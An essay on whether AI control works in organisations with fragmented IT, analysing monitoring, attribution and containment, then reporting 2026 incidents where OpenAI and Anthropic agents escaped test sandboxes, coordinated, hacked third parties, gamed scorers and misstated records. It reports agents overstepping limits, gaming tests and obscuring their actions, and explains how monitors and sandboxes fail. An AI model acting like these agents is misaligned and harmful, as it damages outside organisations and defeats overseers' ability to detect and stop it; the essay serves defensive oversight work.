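# Whether AI Control Works in Organisations with Old and Fragmented IT Systems

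## What AI control assumes about the organisation that uses it

AI control is the practice of keeping an AI system from doing serious harm even if its goals are bad. It differs from alignment, which is the attempt to give a system good goals. People who work on control assume that alignment may have failed without anyone noticing, and ask how much damage the system could then do.

Official documents use the word "control" more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, defines it as "the ability to influence the behaviour of a system in a desired way", which includes halting the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides control into two parts. The first is conventional monitoring and intervention, much of it familiar from cybersecurity. The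 second concerns highly capable systems that may try to undermine the measures used to control them. AI control in the narrow sense belongs to the second part, but inside a company it relies on the same accounts, permissions and logs as the first.

The problem is most serious with agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools, often over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a basic loop in which the model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step and returns the result, and the model plans again. An agent's bad step may have taken effect before anyone reads about it, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it.

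A control guarantee is a claim that harm will be prevented or caught, and it is valid only under stated conditions. Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to document its reasons for accepting a model's remaining risk, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A change in the model, such as a jump in its abilities, could be one such condition. A guarantee also depends on conditions in the organisation around the model, which are easy to leave unwritten because a well-built test meets them automatically.

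### Trusted monitoring and the sandbox

Trusted monitoring means having a less capable but more trusted model, or a person, check a stronger model's actions. The weaker model is more trusted because a company may have good reason to think that an older, smaller model is too limited to scheme, but not that its newest one is. In a typical arrangement, software passes a record of each action to the monitor, which scores how suspicious the action is. Actions with low scores go ahead, and those with high scores are blocked or sent to a person. Because people's time is expensive, the company sets the threshold so that they read only a small fraction of the actions.

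The promise is that the monitor will flag at least a certain share of the harmful actions an agent attempts, while raising a certain number of false alarms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates deployment-time monitoring as often effective, though weaker against deliberate attempts to defeat it. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody has verified that the overseeing models are aligned either, and human reviewers tend to trust automated systems more than they should.

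The second form is the sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from real systems and the internet. Developers give an agent tasks in the sandbox and watch what it does. They assume that nothing the agent does there can affect anything outside, an assumption that failed in OpenAI's test environment in 2026. They also assume that what they learn from the test will remain true afterwards.

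A company that kept its agent in the sandbox permanently would need only the first promise. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some jobs require an agent to act directly in the world. An agent that pays bills, for example, must eventually move real money. Once it does, the company relies on the second promise, on monitoring, and on whatever information its own systems provide.

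### How a company knows who did what

Most sizeable companies keep a directory, a central list of accounts. When someone joins, an administrator creates an account and adds it to groups that carry permissions, so that a buyer can raise an order and a bookkeeper can pay it. When the person leaves, the administrator disables the account, which removes their access. This works fairly well because an employee has a start date, a manager and a last day.

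A machine identity is an account or credential used by a program rather than a person. One common kind is a service account, which is a username and password for a program that runs unattended, such as a nightly transfer of sales figures. Service accounts don't belong to employees, so no resignation prompts anyone to close them. Their passwords often stay in configuration files for years because changing them might break something. When a developer needs a second program to reach the same system, reusing the existing account takes minutes, while getting a new one means filling in a form and waiting.

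An access token lets one piece of software use another without a password. An employee grants one when she clicks "allow" on a scheduling tool's request to read her calendar. Each token gives access to certain data or functions, usually for a limited time, and many work for anyone who holds them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries, warns that keys and tokens are vulnerable to theft when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

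The last piece is the audit log, a record of who did what in a system, and when. Each system keeps its own log, in its own format and with the details its designers chose to record. Larger companies copy these logs into one store that security staff can search. A log entry usually identifies who acted by account name. Whether that name can be traced to one person or program depends on how the company assigns accounts, and searching the logs later can't show who was using a shared account.

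Mergers, old software and unapproved tools each break this up in different ways. After two companies merge, combining their user directories takes years, if it happens at all. Until then, administrators set up links between them, some staff have two accounts each, and service accounts from the acquired firm keep running after everyone who understood them has left. A legacy system (an old system still in use that is hard to update, replace or connect to newer security tools) may accept only one shared login from other programs. It may also log only transfers of money, because that was all accountants needed when it was new.

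Unapproved tools, or shadow IT, never enter the directory, as when an employee connects an outside service with a token. With AI tools (shadow AI), this can now happen almost by accident, because a company could acquire its first agent in a routine software update. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers and financial firms, observe that suppliers are building agents into everyday office software, which puts them in front of non-technical staff by default.

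### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a building-supplies firm bought a smaller rival six years ago and now installs an agent to pay its invoices. The agent reads each emailed invoice, finds the matching purchase order, checks that the goods arrived, updates the supplier's record if the bank details have changed, and releases the payment. It shares a service account with three older programs. One pays the rent and utilities, one imports invoices from the rival's old ledger, and one tidies up duplicate supplier records at night. The accounting system logs only the final payment.

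The firm tests the agent first. It builds a sandbox with a copy of the accounting software, invented suppliers, a new user account that only the agent uses, and a log of every step. A smaller model serves as the trusted monitor. In one run, the agent changes a supplier's bank account to one that isn't on the invoice, then prepares a payment of £18,400 into it. The monitor flags the mismatch and a person stops the payment. Satisfied with the result, the firm starts using the agent for real work, and it later does the same thing again.

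| What happens | Monitor's record in the clean test | Monitor's record in the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the invoice and matches the order | Both documents | Nothing |
| Agent changes the bank details | Old and new details | Nothing |
| Agent pays £18,400 | A request, before the money moves | One line, after the money has moved |
| Account name on the record | Used by the agent only | Used by four programs |

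The monitor is the same model with the same instructions, but it now receives only a date, an amount, a supplier's name and an account name. All of these are in order, because the firm does buy from that supplier and did owe it £18,400. Even a better monitor would let this line pass, so the firm cannot fix the problem by buying a stronger model.

The firm has paid bills through this account for years without disaster, but that does not show that an agent can use it safely. The three older programs do the same few things every time, and nobody designed the arrangement for a program that chooses its own steps. Companies do already know how to supervise people they do not fully trust, and Reid and colleagues agree that much of this carries over to agents, including audit trails and the rule that nobody both initiates and approves a payment. Controls that depend on human speed or on the fear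 of losing one's job do not carry over.

### The six assumptions

The firm's chance of catching a harmful action in time is roughly a product of four shares:

caught in time = *k* × *r* × *d* × *s*

Here *k* is the share of harmful actions that come from agents the firm knows about. Of those, *r* is the share that reach the monitor in a complete and accurate record. Of those in turn, the monitor flags a share *d*, and someone stops a share *s* of the flagged actions before the harm is done. A laboratory test measures *d* and is set up so that the other three equal one. If *d* is 0.95, the test result is 95 per cent. In a company where *k* is 0.9 and *r* and *s* are 0.5 each (invented figures, but not especially pessimistic ones), the share of harmful actions stopped falls to about 21 per cent, even though *d* is still 0.95.

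Inventory, the assumption that the organisation knows every agent it runs, sets *k*. Without it the guarantee of coverage fails, because the firm can claim only that its monitor checks what some of its agents do. If a clerk at the building-supplies firm connects an outside assistant to her mailbox to sort supplier emails, for example, no monitor checks it and no test result applies to it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry, periodically comparing it with the agents that are actually running, and having systems refuse any agent or key that is missing from it. The refusal matters more than the comparison, since a list on its own catches only the agents that somebody remembered to add. An inventory also has to cover agents that should no longer exist. The *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of the Australian government's standard for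 agents, warns of "lingering access" where an organisation fails to retire them properly.

Visibility is the assumption that the monitor receives a complete and accurate record of actions, and it sets *r*. Trusted monitoring depends most directly on this assumption, because a monitor can check only the actions recorded for it. In the invoice case, the missing steps are the ones that would have exposed the agent. Old accounting software is only one cause of such gaps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent's tools may operate outside the monitoring system's boundary, and that the agent's logs can be so long and repetitive that reviewers struggle to learn anything from them.

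If the agent wrote the missing record itself, the record would be fuller, but its accuracy would depend on the system under suspicion. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which language models gave a logical argument for an answer they had taken from a hint. The agencies advise comparing what agents report with what other systems logged, and keeping agents where they cannot write to the logs. Neither measure helps the building-supplies firm much, because its accounting system has no independent record of the earlier steps to compare with the agent's report.

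Attribution is the assumption that each recorded action can be tied to the agent or person who took it. Without it, the organisation loses the guarantee of traceability, which is that a bad action will lead back to its source. Suppose the £18,400 is discovered because the real supplier complains. The log line shows only an account that four programs use. One of them, the nightly tidying program, also has legitimate reasons to alter supplier records, so investigators have as much reason to suspect it as the agent. Investigators can perhaps work out the answer from timings and emails, but this takes days, and all four programs keep running in the meantime. Sharing an account also makes the monitor less effective. If it looks for departures from normal behaviour, it has to compare the agent's actions with a mix of what all four programs normally do.

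The agencies describe a similar situation in a hypothetical example, where an organisation has given a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. When someone misuses that access, the actions run under a trusted identity, the logs look legitimate, and the organisation detects the misuse late. The agencies recommend that developers give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. Reid and colleagues class identity and logging as "foundational" controls, meaning that other controls depend on them.

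Containment, the assumption that an agent can reach only the systems it is meant to reach, stands outside the product. It limits how much damage uncaught actions can do, and without it that limit is not guaranteed. The walls of a sandbox set the limit, but in real use permissions have to set it, and a shared account has every permission its users ever needed. The agent has no reason to open the rival's old ledger, yet it can, because the import program can. The remedy is least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its current task requires. Bengio and colleagues find that this is among the clearest points of consensus on managing agents, with governments and developers largely in agreement. A containment measure can also work where attribution has failed. For example, the bank can refuse any transfer above £5,000 from this account without a second signature, whichever of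 the four programs requests it.

Intervention is the assumption that someone can stop an agent and withdraw its access before the harm is done. It sets *s*, and without it monitoring can detect harm but not prevent it. Payments reach the firm's monitor only after the money has gone, so even a correct alarm comes too late to stop that payment. Some harm also can't be reversed. ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system and had taken another customer off a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted the next day that the agent could not undo this. The six agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions beforehand, and they want the designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks,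 which would seem to rule out the invoice agent.

The other difficulty is that cutting the agent off can interrupt other work. The quickest way is to disable its account, but that also stops the rent from being paid. Changing the password means updating four programs, one of which came with the rival and has no maintainer. People in that position hesitate, especially when the evidence is ambiguous, as it tends to be with a shared account. OpenAI, with far more capable systems in mind, defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A firm that is afraid to switch off its invoice agent has a small version of the same problem, even if the agent never resisted.

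The last assumption, transfer, is that a control that worked in a test will work as well in real use. The firm relies on it when it applies the 0.95 from its sandbox to its own payments. Without it, even a careful test cannot guarantee how well the control will work in real use. Transfer may fail because of the model. Bengio and colleagues say that models can now often detect that they are in a test, which makes the results less trustworthy. It may also fail because real conditions differ from those in the test. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that evaluations of agents' security may "only partially capture real-world deployment conditions", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence on how well safeguards work across diverse real uses.

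Researchers have reason to focus mostly on the first threat, because it gets worse as models improve. For a firm like this one, the second is probably larger, and it is much easier to examine. The firm could repeat its sandbox test with a copy of the shared account, the three older programs running, and the payment-only log. The test would show that the monitor misses the £18,400 before the agent handles any real money.

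## OpenAI's test environment and the intrusion at Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a sandbox during an internal test at OpenAI and reached the internet. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into production systems (the ones that serve real users) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and OpenAI took until 20 July to work out that the intruders were its own agents.

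Several of the conditions that OpenAI has described since the incident would be familiar to the building-supplies firm. They include a service and a credential that were each shared by many programs, and a monitor that received no data from where the problem occurred. Neglected accounting software was not involved, since OpenAI is a young company with plenty of engineers.

### The test and the sandbox

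The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs, and it switches off the usual refusals and filters to measure the most the model can do. OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that it never intended to release, according to the technical report it published on 26 August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already available to customers, also took part.

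Some of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent. Agents that couldn't solve a task as set looked for a way to cheat, and left the sandbox in the process.

OpenAI (2026), in its first public statement on 21 July, called the test environment "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access. They did need to install ordinary software packages, though, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that fetched packages from the internet and kept copies. The sandbox therefore had a neighbour with a connection to the outside, and containment depended on that neighbour behaving exactly as intended. (Anthropic's models also reached outside systems during tests, but they had internet access by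 mistake and did not have to escape, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).)

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but the package service did not keep its users' activity apart, and the agents also began using it to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

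By design, many of the research workloads used the same credential for the package service. This is the same arrangement as the shared service account in the invoice example, but on a much larger scale. The service also had a flaw that nobody knew about in a legacy component that handled credentials. In late June, agents used the flaw and the shared credential to make themselves administrators of the service.

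The last condition concerns monitoring. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) for signs of deception or sabotage. These monitors had mostly covered staff's use of coding agents and some large training runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that they did not run on the evaluations in question. In the earlier formula, *r* was therefore zero for these monitors, whatever their *d*.

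These conditions were not equally important. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the legacy path. Within minutes of midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents got back onto the internet through other unknown flaws in the same service. The credential and the legacy component therefore help to explain the June compromise, but the July escape needed only the shared service and a lack of anyone reading the agents' reasoning. Fixing the credentials alone would not have prevented the July intrusion.

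The research model had, however, been in training during the earlier weeks, when the improvised message board and the unintended internet access were both available. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some use of them, and that this probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea of a message board during the evaluation.

### Four alerts in eight weeks

OpenAI's dated list of events makes it possible to measure the delays. The last column gives the time from 11 July, when agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face.

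| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What it did | Distance from 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | Nothing that stopped the behaviour | 46 days before |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about activity in the research network | Traced it to the evaluation and let the run continue | 14 days before |
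| 5 July | An alert followed the collapse of the package service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual use of credentials | Began stopping runs about five and a half hours later | 8 days after |
| 20 July | Staff matched their evidence with Hugging Face's | Blocked the evaluation completely | 9 days after |

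So OpenAI had three chances to act before anyone at Hugging Face had a problem. Each failed for a somewhat different reason.

The people who saw the behaviour in late May did not run incident response. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board and had not understood what the agents' communication meant. It says this was partly because such behaviour doesn't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. That seems plausible, because researchers see models cheat on exercises all the time and may well have classed this as another case of cheating, while a security engineer would have called it a breach.

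The decision of 27 June is harder to explain. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that its agents were using the package service both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Detection and attribution had worked, but *s* was still zero. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons. One likely reason is that the evaluation was designed to make agents hack things, so an alert about hacking could have seemed normal.

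This also means that people inside OpenAI had come across the message board at least twice before 5 July. The leaders who needed to know about it that day still did not.

The response on 5 July was much stronger. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the package service. They took it offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and soon afterwards reported the flaw to the vendor. But they treated the event as a server compromise, so they rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the message board. Two days later OpenAI restarted the cybersecurity evaluations, which gave very persistent agents another chance to look for flaws in the same product.

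The fixes OpenAI announced in August include clearer rules on who may halt a run and who may approve restarting it, which suggests that staff had not been sure who could order a longer stop. OpenAI also accepted slightly different degrees of blame in its two documents of 26 August. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter post that they "should have".

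All three alerts from security tools (27 June, 5 July and 19 July) came on weekends, and the intrusion began on a Saturday. OpenAI does not mention staffing as a cause, and with only three dates the pattern may be a coincidence. After the intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Some evidence suggests that May was not the only time a warning went no further than the people who noticed it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. These anonymous accounts are weaker evidence than a dated log, but they are consistent with the log.

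### Stopping the agents, and finding them all

The fourth alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. By then, the agents were working on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Between the alert and 17:37, when responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

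Five and a half hours on a Sunday is slow compared with these agents, though not by the standards of ordinary incident response. At Hugging Face, the agents had gone from running code on a single server to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

Switching everything off took much longer. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads involving that family of research models were shut down. On 29 July they found another version of the model still running, with little traffic, and shut it down. OpenAI's inventory had been wrong for those six days, even though the company had built the models itself, only a small number of its staff used the main one, and the whole company was by then looking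 for them.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

Attribution was also slow between the two companies. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

The agents had done part of their work with Hugging Face users' access tokens, which someone had left exposed on the internet. Actions taken with such a token appear under the user's name. The two companies finally confirmed the link between the intrusion and OpenAI's agents by comparing their findings. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that the address of OpenAI's package service had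 turned up in its investigation. Making the connection depended on the two security teams talking to each other, and either company might have made it sooner if each agent had carried an identity that an outsider could read.

Hugging Face, the target of the intrusion, performed better, though not perfectly, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data, and a combination of these signals exposed the intrusion. The disclosure places the detection only in the week of 13 July, so Hugging Face probably caught the agents near the end of their work. By then the agents had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users rely on.

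Hugging Face had a good record of the intruder's actions, which the invoice firm in the earlier example lacks. Its log held more than 17,000 events. The Decoder reports about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, and says Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised whose agents they were. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log, and within hours they reconstructed a timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this usually takes days. In late July it published a longer account, to which OpenAI contributed and which ran to 23 pages, according to Fortune (2026).

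The analysis nearly stalled at the start. Hugging Face first sent its material to leading commercial models hosted by their providers, but the providers' safety filters blocked it. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

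SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary for security professionals, recommends testing any such model on real malicious material before an emergency. This is probably the most practical lesson of the case for most companies. A firm that relies on a hosted model to read its logs may discover during an incident that the model won't read them, and lose hours it could have used to intervene.

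### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI states that if its current monitoring system had been running, it would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". If so, the intrusion was mainly a failure of monitoring coverage, and extending that coverage would largely fix the problem.

The part about detection is believable because the agents wrote very openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token, "potentially outside intended scope". A fairly simple monitor could have flagged that. OpenAI also ran a separate system on records from the incident. Customers can use this system to check an agent's riskier actions before they happen, and OpenAI reports that it would have flagged many of the dangerous steps.

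But the claim is retrospective, and it comes without a false-alarm rate. OpenAI says that, for its reviews of past runs, it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the deployed system includes those improvements, its success on this incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. A system sensitive enough to catch these agents might also have paged the on-call team about dozens of harmless runs that week.

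The lead time of "more than a day" is also less useful than it sounds, although it is a minimum and could have been longer. Agents were on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. On 9 July they ran code inside an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online. They first extracted data from Hugging Face early on 11 July. An alert one day before that would have come two days after containment had failed, and after the first intrusion into someone else's system.

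OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a rule under which the system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the gravest alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Making pausing the default is an improvement, and the two periods total an hour, which fits easily into a day. But the alert of 27 June was not false, and the staff who were paged knew what had caused it and thought the activity could continue. Whether the new rule would have changed their decision depends on whether "this evaluation is supposed to hack things" counts as a reason to call an alert false.

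All of this also assumes that models keep writing down what they intend, but the experiments with hints showed that they do not always do so. According to Fortune (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to keep models from learning to hide their intentions.

The case may not fully apply to ordinary customers, because OpenAI ran the evaluation with fewer safeguards than its products have. In later experiments, it found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI had stronger controls in real use but had not applied them to the test, where the most capable and least restrained models were. The usual worry is the reverse, that controls will be weaker in real use than in tests.

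### The outside inquiry

Most of the account so far comes from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in it. While OpenAI was still investigating, SANS Internet Storm Center advised readers to treat the company's framing as marketing until an independent party confirmed it, which has since happened in part.

Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Three people could not read that much, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable".

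The inquiry supports the basic account that agents meant to be isolated found one another, cooperated and attacked Hugging Face, but it corrects OpenAI's first explanation of their motive. OpenAI said in July that the agents were after the test's solutions. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had already got a correct answer by cheating and wrongly expected the scorer to reject it.

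OpenAI credits Hugging Face with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. But in METR's data, a large share of the agents stopped early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. Some of the attack may have ended because the runs ended, rather than because anyone intervened.

Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts an agent had deliberately made the record misstate what it did. All the examples the team saw were small tests and easy to notice. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records, but in either case the agents had tried to obscure what they did.

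The inquiry did not cover the questions that matter most here. Greenblatt lists exclusions including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs. The inquiry also left out the training incidents of May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so OpenAI is the only source for the explanation of why three warnings failed to stop the runs and for the claim about paging. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check key findings, but CrowdStrike was also helping OpenAI's lawyers.

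OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the inquiry's report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. In a footnote, it also admits that some of its editing decisions took account of the risk that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators. This is a fair reason to read the report as reliable on what the agents did but as containing almost nothing about how OpenAI managed them.

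### The repairs, and the escape of 20 September

OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment within days and paused some training for two weeks. On 18 August, it described new sandboxes designed so that the failure of one service would not by itself allow internet access. Its technical report also describes a second, independent layer of network restrictions for risky workloads, and tools for halting every evaluation of a given type at once. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of reasoning to all training and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools.

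Containment failed again on 20 September, 25 days after that report. An agent being trained on web search was working with a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead) had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the emergency stop also did not work properly.

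However, OpenAI responded very differently than it had on 27 June. It stopped the affected run, and within a week it had suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On the public evidence, the halt was far larger than in July even though the escape was far smaller. The company had apparently become much more willing to stop, but its means of stopping were still unreliable.

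A written safety case may have helped, though it did not prevent the escape. Because the company had written down the assumption, staff could see which other runs depended on it. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on frontier models.

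Attribution remained a problem in the same week. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, said that agents which appeared to come from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this, so months after the event outsiders still could not be sure whose agents they were.

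The pause ended on 1 October. On 23 October OpenAI announced that frontier models would no longer have any internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The August measures restricted a connection and relied on those restrictions, whereas an offline environment has no approved connection for an agent to misuse.

OpenAI tested its new barriers by having its strongest models attack them. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the results included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that OpenAI had isolated from one another. These were the same kinds of failure as in July, but this time OpenAI was looking for them. The results are good evidence that the testing is serious, but they are also a reason to doubt that any particular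 version of the sandbox will contain the next model.

OpenAI published its rules on halting AI workloads in November. On the 9th, its *Safety* news page announced Control Room, a tool to "track and stop AI workloads", which would address the slow shutdown of 19 July and the stray model of 29 July. On the 18th, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the full arrangement. Models train without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test containment, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

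The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, and in June nobody gave that order. The automatic stop removes the need for an order only when a model reaches the internet. The June alert was about suspicious activity inside the network, and people may still have to make the decision in such cases. Other companies could copy both measures, but they could not so easily copy the offline environment, because an agent that pays invoices has to be able to reach the bank.

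## Anthropic's outsourced security tests, 2026

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began searching its own past tests for anything similar. It found that its agents had entered the real systems of three organisations, and later found a fourth case. The agents were working in a test environment run by Irregular, a company that checks AI models for security risks before release. Anthropic had instructed the agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic says neither company had realised this.

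Containment therefore failed without a break-out. Unlike OpenAI's sandbox, Irregular's would have failed with much weaker agents, because the connection was already there.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs, and then a fourth

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, hacking tasks much like those in ExploitGym. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Six of those runs ended in unauthorised access. In four of the six, Opus 4.7 entered the systems of the same organisation, where it obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data.

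In each of the other two runs, the agent broke into one organisation's systems. Mythos 5, a more capable model, put harmful software in a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, whose systems the agent then entered. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets before getting into a third organisation's online application.

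The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the time it published had not noticed anything. The software library's own security systems removed the harmful package after about an hour, the only quick response by an outside party that is known.

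In a longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic disclosed two things it had not reported in July: one of the Opus 4.7 runs had also deleted a user's account, and an early version of Opus 4.6 had been involved in a fourth incident in January. For the July review, Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they had missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR.

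Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that showed any. The search found the same four incidents, which spanned seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

In the January run, the agent accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It recognised that the task was impossible and used the command for giving up, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software around the model. The agent tried to give up seven more times. It also looked for other ways to finish the task, and got into a third party's machine, where it read one person's personal information. Nobody was there to end the session. It ended only when the agent had used up its allowance of text, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity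 Incident*.

### Complete transcripts that nobody read in time

Like Hugging Face, Anthropic had a detailed record, and its record included the agent's reasoning. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that the year's incidents generally left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. Once Anthropic's staff looked, they found the first three incidents in about a day. But the transcripts from April were by then about three months old, and staff found the January one after about seven months.

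Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains the delay. The company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The document does not give the sample size, so the calculation below uses invented figures.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If a company reviews a random share *p* of its runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the six is

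1 − (1 − *p*)⁶

| Share reviewed | Runs to review | Chance of including at least one of the six | Chance of including all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | Less than 0.001% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 56,402 | 95% | 14% |

One hit would probably have been enough to prompt a wider search. Even so, a company that reviewed 14,000 transcripts would have been slightly more likely than not to see nothing wrong. No sample of the 141,006 transcripts, however large, could have included the January run, because it was in a set that the July review had left out.

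These figures are also optimistic, because they rest on the assumption that a reviewer who gets the right transcript will recognise the problem. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent took about 1,800 actions before it came across the real company. If reviewers recognised the problem in only half of the affected runs they reviewed, the 47 per cent would fall to 26 per cent.

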